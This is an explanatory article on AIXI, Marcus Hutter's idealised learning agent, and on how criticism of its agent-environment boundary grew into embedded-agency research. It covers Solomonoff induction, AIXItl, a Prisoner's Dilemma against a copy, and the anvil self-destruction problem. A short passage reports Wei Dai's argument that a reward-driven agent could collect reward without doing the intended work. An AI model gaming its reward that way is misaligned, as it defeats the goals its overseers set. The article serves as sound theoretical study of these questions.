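# From the criticism of AIXI to embedded agency: how an objection became a research program

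## AIXI and the line it draws between agent and environment

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Its formula specifies which action the agent should take next, given any past experience, to collect the most reward from a world it does not know. Computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in a technical report in March 2000, combining a theory of prediction from the 1960s with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. No computer can evaluate the formula, so practical programs can at best approximate it. Hutter offers AIXI as a definition of the goal of artificial intelligence.

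From 2003, a group of critics objected that AIXI is defined as computing its actions outside the world it acts on, while every real machine is part of that world. The physics that moves the objects around a robot or a data centre also runs its processor, and those objects can damage it, copy it or read its memory. An agent that is part of the world it acts on is called an embedded agent, and the attempt to define ideal learning and acting for such an agent has grown from an objection to AIXI into its own research program.

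The critics are Eliezer Yudkowsky and others around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, earlier the Singularity Institute) and the discussion site LessWrong. The other camp is the universal-AI researchers, Hutter and his students and collaborators, who develop AIXI and its variants. Both camps like to define an ideal first and worry afterwards about how much computation it needs, and members of the two have written papers together.

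### The cycle of action and percept

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes an agent's interaction with its environment as a series of cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The actions and percepts so far form the history, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of $m$ cycles.

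Chess fits this scheme, with moves as actions, the board position as the observation, and a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 at all other times. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a thesis that Hutter supervised, gives a simpler example. The player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The player should always guess one if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, which the player has to work out from the history.

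Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited tape for memory, connected by two one-way tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations. Most of the later dispute goes back to the condition that these two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible".

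If the agent knows how its environment behaves, or at least knows the probabilities, it can in principle choose well by working through every possible future and taking the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter finds this case unremarkable. The difficulty is an environment the agent does not know, and for that he draws on the work of Ray Solomonoff.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff asked how to predict the next bit of a sequence when nothing is known about its source except that some computation produces it. His answer was to let every possible program make a prediction and to trust short programs more than long ones. The weight he gave to a string $x$ is

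$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program; $U(p)=x*$ means that program $p$ prints something beginning with $x$; and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The factor $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the probability of producing $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. As Legg points out, a C program that prints 1 forever takes one short line, while one that prints the digits of π needs at least ten times as much text. The endless sequence of ones therefore starts with far more weight. The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

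The probabilities $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ sum to less than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing another bit. These programs contribute to $M(x)$ but to neither continuation. A probability assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

There is a second version of the same idea that makes the theorems easier to see. In place of single programs it mixes all semimeasures $\nu$ that a program can approximate from below, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. The resulting mixture $\xi$ agrees with $M$ up to a constant factor. Since every computable distribution $\mu$ is one of the terms in the sum, the whole can never be smaller than that term:

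$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Nearly everything else follows from this inequality. Suppose a forecaster's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the total loss of Solomonoff prediction exceeds that of any computable forecaster $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence is and whatever generates it.

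If $\mu$ actually is the source of the data, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities sum to at most $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$ over an infinite sequence. Solomonoff proved this in 1978, and Legg shows that the key step in the proof is the inequality above. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is below 35. Because the total is finite, the errors must approach zero.

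The bound is not constant for every measure of error, though. For losses between 0 and 1 per step, Hutter bounds the excess loss by $2\ln 2\,K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L\ln 2\,K(\mu)}$, where $L$ is the total loss of a predictor that knows the true source. If $K(\mu)$ is again 100 bits, Solomonoff's predictor may lose up to about 1,800 more than that predictor when $L = 10{,}000$, and up to about 16,800 more when $L = 1{,}000{,}000$. Relative to $L$, the bound falls from 18 per cent to under 2 per cent.

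The convergence result requires realizability, meaning that the process that generates the data must be among the hypotheses. This seems to be a weak restriction when the mixture includes all computable processes, and it is hard to object to for passive prediction, such as predicting the motion of planets.

### AIXI's action rule

AIXI puts Solomonoff's weights in the place of the unknown probabilities. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

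$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ are the real history, and the rest are one imagined future, so a program that gets any past percept wrong contributes nothing.

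The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life in that imagined future. To its left, sums and maxima alternate, one pair for each remaining cycle. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum picks the best action. They alternate in this order because the agent will choose each future action after seeing what came before. The $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation with a history one cycle longer.

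AIXI learns only in the sense that programs drop out of the last sum in its equation when the history contradicts them; the equation has no separate learning procedure. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. The free choices are the universal machine $U$, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the lifetime $m$.

### A world of two programs

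Suppose that $U$ had only two programs. The agent has a left and a right lever. Under program A, 3 bits long, the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever 0. Under program B, 5 bits long, the left lever also pays 1, but the right one pays 3. The weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$. Divided by their sum, 5/32, they become 0.8 and 0.2. (AIXI's formula skips this division, because a common factor does not alter which action comes out best.)

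With one cycle left, the left lever is worth 1 and the right lever $0.8\cdot 0+0.2\cdot 3=0.6$. AIXI pulls the left lever.

With three cycles left, AIXI instead tries the right lever first. Three pulls on the left give 3. If the agent starts on the right, it sees 0 with probability 0.8, switches to the left lever and ends with 2; with probability 0.2 it sees 3, stays on the right and ends with 9. The expected total is $0.8\cdot 2+0.2\cdot 9=3.4$. An agent that had to commit to all three pulls in advance could not expect more than 3. The extra 0.4 comes entirely from the alternation of sums and maxima, which lets the second pull depend on the first percept. AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, without a separate instruction to explore.

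Now the agent pulls the right lever and receives 3. Program A had predicted 0, so this single failed prediction removes it from the sum, leaving only B's 1/32. A's normalised weight falls from 0.8 to 0, and B's rises from 0.2 to 1.

The change is so abrupt because both programs are deterministic. When hypotheses assign probabilities, their weights change gradually. Legg gives the example of a coin that may have two heads, two tails, or one of each, and each possibility starts with a third of the weight. After four heads in a row, the fair coin still has a weight of 1/17 and the two-headed coin has 16/17.

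The same toy example shows how realizability can fail. If the right lever gives a reward of 2, both programs are wrong and the sum is empty. AIXI itself always has a program left in the sum, because for any finite history there is some program that prints it. But outside the realizable case, the remaining programs are not guaranteed to be right about the next cycle.

### Why the guarantee weakens for an agent that acts

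A weather forecaster sees the weather whatever the forecast was, but an agent sees only what followed the action it took. If the agent with the two levers always plans just one cycle ahead, it pulls the left lever forever. Both programs predict every resulting percept correctly, so their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If B is the true program, the agent forgoes 2 units of reward in each cycle without ever making a wrong prediction. AIXI's longer planning fixes this case, but predicting well still does not guarantee acting well. Hutter shows that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth along the actions it actually takes, though they may still be wrong about the alternatives.

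Hutter gives two small examples of how badly an agent can do when it doesn't know its environment. In HeavenHell, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 in every later cycle. There are two possible worlds, and the good action in one is the bad action in the other. An agent that knows which world it is in collects a total reward of $m$, but any one agent that doesn't know will collect nothing in one of the two. In OnlyOne, only one of $N$ actions earns a reward, and in the worst case the agent tries all the wrong ones first. Naming the right action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the number of errors grows like 2 to the power of the environment's complexity. For 20 bits that is about a million errors, while a prediction problem of the same complexity has a total squared error below 7.

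A cleverer agent would face the same problem in these examples, so they do not count against AIXI in particular, but they do limit what anyone can prove about it. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For certain restricted classes of environment, a variant of AIXI reaches the best possible long-run average reward if any policy can. Hutter presents the stronger claim, that AIXI is universally optimal, as something he expects to hold. Universal-AI researchers themselves later proved that the choice of the universal machine $U$, which has little effect on a predictor, matters much more for an agent that acts.

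### AIXItl

AIXI is incomputable. Evaluating the formula requires knowing which programs reproduce the history, and a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the right percept on the next. Hutter classes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

For this reason he also defined AIXItl, a computable variant with a bound $l$ on program length and a bound $t$ on running time per cycle. The programs it searches through are candidate agents, whereas the programs $q$ in AIXI's formula are candidate environments. Each candidate agent must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl admits only candidates with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under Solomonoff's weights.

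Before the first cycle, Hutter's AIXItl writes out every string up to a chosen proof length, checks which are valid proofs that a program never overestimates its expected future reward, and keeps the programs they cover. It discards programs longer than $l$. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history and assigns an estimate of zero to any that has not answered after $t$ steps. It then performs the action of the program with the highest estimate.

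There are about $2^l$ programs to run for $t$ steps each, so one cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. At $l=100$, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, this is already about $10^{30}$ times $t$. The search through the proofs is done only once, but Hutter expects it to take far longer still. A theorem guarantees that AIXItl's estimate of its expected reward is always at least as high as that of any candidate within the bounds that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward. The theorem does not cover programs that act well but have no such proof. It also does not cover AIXItl itself, which runs for far more than $t$ steps per cycle.

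### Where the boundary enters

Hutter introduces AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment". He uses "embedded" to mean that the agent exchanges signals with an environment, while AIXI's critics use it to mean that the environment physically contains the agent. AIXI is embedded only in Hutter's sense. The assumption that separates the two senses is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, and it has three components.

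One assumption is that the environment cannot change the agent's policy. AIXI computes its actions on a private tape, and no event in the environment can alter that computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", since percepts change what it does but nothing changes the rule by which it responds to them. They cite the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, which the 2018 survey *Embedded Agency* also used in its pictures of the two kinds of agent. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game runs the player's brain. The assumption appears in AIXI's formula as a series of maxima, one for every cycle up to $m$, so AIXI evaluates each plan as if the same maximiser will still be choosing actions at the end.

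AIXI's input and output channels are also fixed. Actions go out through one and percepts come in through the other, and the sets of possible actions and percepts never change. In Legg's description of the model, the agent can influence the environment only through its action signals. A physical computer also gives off heat, draws current and takes up space, and other things in the world can respond to these effects. They can also cut or reroute its sensors and reward wire. AIXI's hypotheses can describe a world in which the percepts turn strange after some action, but not one in which the action channel no longer exists.

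The last component is AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis class. Every hypothesis is a program, and no program computes what AIXI does. This is harmless in most applications, because each hypothesis receives the actions as input and does not have to generate them, so the environment can be computable given those actions. It becomes a problem when the world contains AIXI, a second AIXI, or anything whose behaviour depends on what AIXI computes. A full description of such a world has to generate AIXI's actions, which no program can do, so the true world is not among the hypotheses and realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter state that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. They add that finding its exact action may not even be limit-computable, unless one tolerates a small error.

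The components are separable, and later proposals often remove one and leave the others. For example, an ordinary computable learner can be among the hypotheses of a Solomonoff predictor and still assume, when it plans, that nothing will ever overwrite its code.

### The complaint that AIXI cannot run

An older and more familiar objection is that AIXI is useless because no computer can run it. Hutter himself calls this limitation the model's major drawback, and AIXItl was a first reply, though hardly a practical one. By 2012 he could point to a better one, an approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

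That progress does not answer the critics' objection. The program that learned Pacman ran on a computer outside the maze, and nothing in the game could affect its memory, so the approximation kept the boundary between agent and environment. Unlimited computing power would not remove that boundary, because a machine that could evaluate AIXI's formula in full would still be a physical thing with a memory and a power supply, and the formula has no term for either. Incomputability plays a part in the third component, but that complaint is about what AIXI can represent, which a faster computer would not change.

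Hutter had noticed part of the problem in a text dated January 2003. In a passage on mortal robots, he describes one that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. It receives no reward from then on, and it had too little time beforehand to learn about charging. He proposes protecting such robots the way animals are protected, with reflexes, inborn behaviour and a guarded childhood. This treats the failure as the result of too little learning. He does not consider in the passage whether an agent like AIXI could learn about the danger at all, when the thing that stops is its own computation.

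## The 2003 challenge: AIXItl against its own copy

The first objections to AIXI concerned its goals. On 24 April 2002, Hutter invited the members of a mailing list to discuss his model, and Wei Dai (2002) replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*. Dai, a computer engineer who later worked with the critics on decision theory, pointed out that AIXI's rewards come from the environment, so its makers have to build their goals into some procedure there that judges the agent's work. Unless that judge is as intelligent as the agent, Dai argued, the agent will find ways to get the reward without doing the work, much as a drug abuser does. He wanted the goals to be inside the agent and to concern the state of the world, since people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die.

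Dai accepted Hutter's picture of two separate computers and asked which of them should hold the goals. Early in 2003, on the artificial general intelligence (AGI) mailing list, Yudkowsky challenged the picture itself by asking what happens when the environment contains a second copy of the agent.

### A fair task, scored by reward

Before giving the task, Yudkowsky promised the list "an intuitively fair, physically realizable challenge with important real-world analogues", which humans could solve by a kind of reasoning that AIXItl lacks. Success would be measured only by reward, so nobody could reply that AIXItl had done well by its own standard and merely failed to share human values. The task also had to be one that somebody could in principle set up, so he chose AIXItl as the target rather than AIXI, which is incomputable.

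The claim conflicted with what people on the list believed about AIXItl. Hutter keeps a page of unsigned messages from the list, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, and one of them describes AIXItl as provably as intelligent as any program within its length limit, up to a constant factor and an added constant. That description would cover a human whose behaviour a program could reproduce within AIXItl's bounds on length and time, so it would be wrong if such a human reliably earned more reward than AIXItl. Hutter's theorem itself would still hold, because it covers only programs that come with a short proof that they never overestimate their reward, and a human has no such proof.

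Legg, who was on the list, guessed that the task involved Gödel statements. The tester would show AIXItl a series of mathematical statements, including some Gödel statements, ask whether each was true, and reward correct answers. If a formal system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true but the system cannot prove it. Some philosophers and scientists, including the physicist Roger Penrose, have concluded that humans can see truths that machines cannot, and Legg thought his own guess sounded too much like Penrose.

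Yudkowsky replied that he meant something different, and that AIXItl would do well on Legg's task. He argued that people know only that a formal system's Gödel statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. People believe mathematics is consistent by induction, because nobody has found a contradiction so far, and AIXItl is as good at induction as they are. He expected AIXItl to start with something like the rules of an ordinary formal system, drop them for something more complex as soon as it lost reward on a Gödel statement, and eventually work out whatever procedure the examiner was using to mark the answers.

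He even expected AIXItl to beat comparable humans by a wide margin. A person who has learned to answer "true" to a series of Gödel statements might also answer "true" to the one built from their own reasoning, and so make it false.

Yudkowsky made a stronger form of the claim to Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente. Yudkowsky said that humans can easily solve a class of physically realizable problems that AIXI, as far as he could tell, cannot solve even in principle. Goertzel answered that he didn't see this and didn't believe it. He gave no counterargument and said he had not thought very hard about AIXI; Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't either. Their underlying disagreement was about whether Goertzel could safely work out an AI's morality by experiment as he went along. Yudkowsky wanted AIXI as a test case because it is completely defined, so nobody who misjudged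 it could appeal to a feature still to be added.

### One move against a copy

The task was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In this game, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. With a common set of payoffs, the agent's reward is:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
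| **The agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that the agent treats the other player's move as independent of its own, and assigns probability $p$ to the other player cooperating. Cooperating is worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $5p + (1-p) = 1+4p$. Defecting is worth $1+p$ more, so it is the better choice for every value of $p$.

Now suppose the agent knows that both players will make the same move, because they run the same program on the same input. Then only two outcomes in the table are possible, and the agent earns 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

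A human who learns that the other player is an exact copy can reason that both will make the same move, and so cooperate. AIXI's formula tends to favor defection. It weights each program by its length and by whether it reproduces the history, and the action being considered doesn't affect that weight. If the candidate programs are "the other player cooperates" and "the other player defects", AIXI uses the same two weights to evaluate both of its moves, and defects because that gives the higher expected reward.

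AIXI also cannot represent its copy exactly, because its hypothesis class contains neither AIXI nor the copy. AIXItl has the same limitation, since it runs for far longer than the programs it considers. A separate fault would remain even if AIXI could include a program that runs the copy and outputs its move. AIXI would not know that move in advance, and it would still evaluate both of its own moves against each possibility, ignoring what its own choice implies about the copy's.

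One kind of hypothesis, an "echo", does favour cooperation. It is a short program in AIXI's class that reads the agent's action and returns it as the other player's move. If an echo, a player that always cooperates and a player that always defects have equal weight, cooperating is worth $(3+3+0)/3 = 2$ and defecting is worth $(1+5+1)/3 \approx 2.33$, so AIXI defects. If the echo has half the weight and the others a quarter each, cooperating wins by 2.25 to 2. Whether AIXI cooperates in its single move therefore depends on how long these programs happen to be on the chosen universal machine.

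AIXItl would also reject a candidate agent that made the right argument. Suppose a candidate infers that the other machine is running the same code, and therefore reports that cooperating will earn 3. With the three equal weights above, the expected reward of cooperating is 2. Because the candidate has overestimated, no valid proof can show that it never does, and AIXItl discards it before play begins.

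### The Golden Law

Yudkowsky thought the problem was that AIXI's way of deciding cannot handle "Golden correlations". He told Goertzel that he had explained the term to only two other people, but he did explain the principle behind it on the list, in a reply to Dai. He named this principle the Golden Law, by analogy with the Golden Rule.

In *Re: Status of Superrationality*, posted to another list that May, Yudkowsky (2003) again set out the law's descriptive and prescriptive halves. The descriptive half is that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes return identical or correlated outputs, however far apart they run. Two calculators of the same model both show 56 for 7 times 8 without needing to exchange a signal. The prescriptive half is that an agent should choose as if its decision controlled the output of the abstract computation, and therefore of every machine that runs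 it. An agent that follows this rule cooperates with its copy, because the computation returns either "cooperate" in both places or "defect" in both.

Yudkowsky stressed that the law does not imply altruism. In the payoffs above, each player cooperates to get 3 for itself and need not care about the other. He presented the law as a general principle, with superrationality as a special case. Superrationality is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's name for the idea that equally rational players in a symmetrical game should expect to reach the same answer and choose accordingly.

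Dai had a simpler formulation. As Yudkowsky reports it, one should compare actions A and B by applying one's utility function to the state of the multiverse given that one chooses A, and then given that one chooses B. In symbols, the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

where $s$ ranges over the possible states of everything that exists and $U(s)$ is how good each state is. Against an exact copy, $P(\text{the copy cooperates} \mid \text{I cooperate})$ is 1, and the rule again gives 3 against 1. In this formula, the probabilities may change with the action even if the action has no physical effect on the other player.

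The talk of a multiverse came from an exchange on the second list that February. Dai (2003), in *Re: Parallel Universes*, and Yudkowsky (2003), in a reply the same evening, discussed how anyone can make meaningful choices if all possible universes exist. In Dai's example, a computer prints the millionth binary digit of pi but gets it wrong in 1 per cent of the branches of the multiverse. Someone who cannot calculate the digit but always guesses what the printout shows will be right in 99 per cent of the branches. So a rule for guessing can be good or bad across many branches at once, even though the digit is the same in all of them.

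Yudkowsky treated Dai's rule and his own as the same idea, but they may differ. Dai's "given that I choose A" includes every statistical link between a choice and the world, even those that come from a common cause, while Yudkowsky's Golden Law counts only links between similar decision processes. Dai's later proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), also treats a choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places.

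The two players also have to be fairly similar before cooperating becomes the better choice. If the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q) = 5-4q$. Cooperating is better only if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Yudkowsky told Dai that the correlation between imperfectly matched agents would be imperfect but not zero. With these payoffs, a nonzero correlation is not enough on its own. When $q$ is 60 per cent, defecting is worth 2.6 and cooperating only 1.8.

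Dai doubted that game theorists accepted superrationality as valid. In May, Hal Finney, a programmer on the second list, told Yudkowsky he believed the consensus was that cooperating is irrational even if it leads to a better outcome. He compared the case with Newcomb's problem, another puzzle in which the supposedly irrational choice leaves people richer. Yudkowsky said for the record that he disagreed with the consensus about what rationality is.

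Both sides accept the payoffs. The orthodox argument holds the copy's move fixed, so defecting adds 1 or 2 to the reward, depending on that move. Yudkowsky would answer that the larger gain comes from comparing 5 with 3, and that an exact copy can never reach the outcome worth 5. Scoring the contest by reward avoids the argument over the word "rational". Two copies get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect.

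### What repeated play could teach

A single move gives AIXI no chance to learn, so suppose instead that two copies play many rounds and always receive the same percepts. They run the same computation on the same history, so they make the same move every time, including when they experiment. Each copy receives a reward of 1 the first time both defect, which rules out an opponent that always cooperates, and a reward of 3 the first time both cooperate, which rules out one that always defects.

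Fixed schedules are harder to rule out. A schedule such as "defect once, then cooperate forever" fits one joint defection followed by any run of joint cooperation, and it implies that the next defection will earn 5. Let the echo have weight $w$ and this schedule $1-w$, with $N$ rounds left. Cooperating throughout earns $3N$. Defecting once as a test leads to a total of $1+3(N-1)$ if the echo is right and $5N$ if the schedule is. The test is worth making when

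$$N > \frac{w}{1-w}$$

At $w=0.9$, the agent tests if more than nine rounds remain. Its copy does the same at the same moment, so both receive 1. This rules out the schedule, and each loses 2 points. A longer schedule can still account for the new round, but unlike the echo, it has to specify each irregular test, and the added length lowers its weight.

So AIXI could probably learn to cooperate with its copy if it cooperates at least once. An agent that always defects sees only 1s, which the echo hypothesis and the permanent-defector hypothesis predict equally well. This sketch considers only a handful of hypotheses, and it does not prove that AIXItl, which requires proofs, would learn to cooperate.

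Yudkowsky's answer to Legg supports the same conclusion. He had said that AIXItl would learn the examiner's procedure perfectly if the examiner, or some program that could imitate it, ran within AIXItl's bounds. The copy exceeds those bounds, but a very short program can imitate it in this game. By this standard, his claim to Goertzel that AIXI cannot solve such problems "even in principle" was too strong for the repeated game.

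Hutter appears to expect this sort of learning. In the LessWrong discussion *The Problem with AIXI*, a commenter who had talked with him reports his view that an agent with a camera will see the results of its own actions and use them to model its hardware, as people see their own hand when they write. If the camera also showed the copy, the agent could learn that the two always move together, even before the first game. That would make the comparison fairer, since the human comes to the single game with a lifetime of experience and AIXItl may come with none.

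The echo hypothesis that AIXI would learn this way is still false, because it treats the agent's move as the cause of the copy's move. If a memory fault makes one machine defect, the hypothesis predicts that the other will defect too, but the other machine has no fault and cooperates. The hypothesis leads to the right move as long as the machines stay in step. Yudkowsky originally promised a task that requires reasoning AIXItl does not have, and that part of his claim holds up better than the prediction that AIXItl must earn less.

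The amount of reward at stake also weakens the challenge. In one game, a defecting AIXItl earns 2 points less than a cooperating human, and a guarantee with an added constant can allow for that loss. A long series of games could add up to a serious loss, but it would also provide experience from which AIXItl might learn. The challenge is therefore strongest when a first meeting between copies matters a great deal and neither has had any practice. Humans rarely face such meetings, but programs could face them more often because they are easy to copy.

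*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a later attempt to defeat AIXItl on reward alone, without a copy. The player sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$, presses one of two buttons, and then sees a 256-bit string $s$ that produces $h$ when run through SHA-512, a standard scrambling function. Button 1 always pays a dollar, whatever the strings are. A human soon ignores them and presses 1. An agent that tries to predict all its percepts would have to recover $s$ from $h$, which takes far more computation than any practical time limit allows. Removing the time limit $t$ would remove this difficulty, but it would not help against the copy, because an unbounded AIXI would face another unbounded AIXI.

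## The anvil: whether AIXI can learn that it can die

Unlike the game between two copies of AIXItl, the anvil thought experiment lets the agent destroy the machine that runs it. AIXI controls a robot, which drops an anvil on its own head because some hypothesis predicts a reward for doing so. The anvil actually stops AIXI's computation, an outcome that critics say AIXI cannot represent.

Yudkowsky made this charge in a comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before LessWrong opened in early 2009. Replying to a claim that enough computing time would turn AIXItl into a working AI, he said that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually drop the anvil, since neither can conceive of an outside event that changes how it computes. He also objected that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always recover what it has lost. A reader replied that only the optimality results need this assumption.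 AIXItl could still run in a world where some losses are permanent, the reader argued, and might survive there if its makers let it learn physics before giving it full use of its limbs.

### Actions that seem to have no effect

By December 2011, the anvil problem was familiar on LessWrong. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2011) agreed that a physical approximation of AIXI was likely to destroy itself for spare parts, but he expected a worse failure, in which the agent comes to doubt that its decisions have any effect.

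His agent, A, runs on a computer inside an indestructible box, so no anvil can harm it. Wires carry its percepts in and its actions out. Suppose A works out the physics of its world. Two programs then predict its percepts perfectly. One simulates the world outside the box and sets the signal on the output wire to whatever action A chooses. The other simulates everything, including the computer in the box, and only reads A's percepts off the input wire. It ignores the actions A feeds it, because the simulated computer already produces them.

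The program that simulates everything is shorter, since it needs no instructions for finding the output wire and overwriting its signal. Christiano put the difference at around 10,000 bits. Solomonoff's weights therefore favour the shorter program by a factor of $2^{10{,}000}$. It predicts that A will receive the same rewards whatever A does.

One commenter doubted that this would matter, correctly noting that a program that predicts the same reward for every action adds the same amount to each action's expected reward, so it cannot change which action comes out best. But the choice then depends on the remaining programs, and the sensible one has very little weight among them. For example, another program might ignore A's actions except for a clause that grants full reward forever if A sends some signal it has never sent before. If the clause takes 100 bits, this program still outweighs the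 sensible one by $2^{9{,}900}$, and no past percept contradicts it. Each failed experiment eliminates one such clause, but there are far more of them than A could test. This would explain why Christiano expected A to behave erratically.

Christiano's agent fails because its hypotheses include its own computation. The argument does not apply to AIXI or AIXItl, because neither has such a hypothesis. The agent with the anvil is supposed to fail for the opposite reason, that its hypotheses leave its own computation out.

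### The argument of 2014

In March 2014 Rob Bensinger set out the anvil problem at length, combining Yudkowsky's arguments with some of his own. His post *Solomonoff Cartesianism* listed symptoms of AIXI's boundary, including "immortalism", which means that AIXI always expects more percepts. The follow-up, *The Problem with AIXI*, is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for the critics, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

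Rob's argument starts from AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs that print percepts. After the anvil lands, there are no more percepts to print. If every program prints forever, none of them describes this event. Xia proposes adding programs that halt. She also suggests a DEATH symbol, with a rule that only DEATH may follow it.

Bensinger replies, as Rob, that these programs would have too little weight. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces AIXI's history is $n$ bits long and goes on to print more scenes of the laboratory. A program that does the same but halts when the anvil fills the camera's view needs $c$ additional bits for that instruction. The ratio of their weights is

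$$\frac{2^{-(n+c)}}{2^{-n}} = 2^{-c}$$

Past data cannot change this ratio, because the two programs produce the same output for everything that has happened so far. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the halting program has 1/1,024 of the other's weight, and if it takes 20 bits, about a millionth. A program that keeps running but prints a blank percept forever after the anvil falls also needs an extra instruction, so its weight is reduced in the same way.

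The effect on AIXI's choice depends on how much it stands to lose. Suppose it earns 0.5 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. With $c=10$, the possibility of death lowers the expected total for dropping the anvil by about 0.49. With $c=20$, it lowers the total by only about 0.0005, which a very small expected gain would outweigh.

Xia objects that some sequences do show signs of ending. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever. Rob accepts the example but says that the history of a robot approaching a cliff won't look like a countdown, because every run of zeros and every punishment in it has eventually ended. He compares AIXI to a person whose toaster has burned and cut them in implausible ways all morning, but who still wouldn't conclude that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

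The penalty also applies to a program that predicts a jackpot after the blow, since it too has to describe an unprecedented event. Suppose this program also needs 10 extra bits, and predicts a reward of 1 per cycle instead of 0.5. Its expected gain is about 0.49, which exactly cancels the expected loss from death. AIXI then drops the anvil if the jackpot program is one bit shorter, but not if it is one bit longer. So the argument gives a reason to think that AIXI underestimates the risk of death, but it does not establish that AIXI would kill itself.

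The argument also assumes that the program with more laboratory scenes is the shorter one. Cyan, a statistician who commented on *The Problem with AIXI*, thought the opposite. By the time AIXI has learned how the world works, its leading programs describe a world in which crushed electronics stop sending signals. A program that printed laboratory scenes after the blow would have to make an exception for one computer, which would make the program longer. If the exception adds 10 bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the signal stopping.

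Another commenter answered that every program in AIXI's class must already single out that computer, because it prints that computer's percepts. This is true, but a program can single it out with a simple rule such as "print the voltage on this wire", which gives a constant zero once the wire is dead. Bensinger held that for every program with an accurate view of the hardware, simpler ones will match its account of the past and then predict the future incorrectly. Neither side measured the length of an actual program, so we don't know which continuation is simpler.

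### The specialist's reply

Bensinger showed drafts to three AIXI researchers and posted their comments anonymously. One called the dialogue far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI. Another replied directly to the charge that AIXI cannot learn that it exists and that it can die.

This specialist imagined AIXI running on a "fantastic chip" in a robot that receives its rewards by radio. For such an agent, the specialist argued, there is no real difference between the end of all observations and a constant observation such as "black" or "nothing", which can come with a constant reward, either neutral or the worst possible. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable version of this. The specialist concluded that AIXI can learn to avoid the anvil from how percepts follow actions, without understanding its own workings, just as humans don't fully understand theirs. The specialist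 likewise treated altered hardware as a change in the environment.

The specialist also denied that the anvil reveals a fault peculiar to AIXI, since any learner, including a human, may drop it before learning that this is a bad idea. Cyan said much the same about his children, who would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents had not watched over them.

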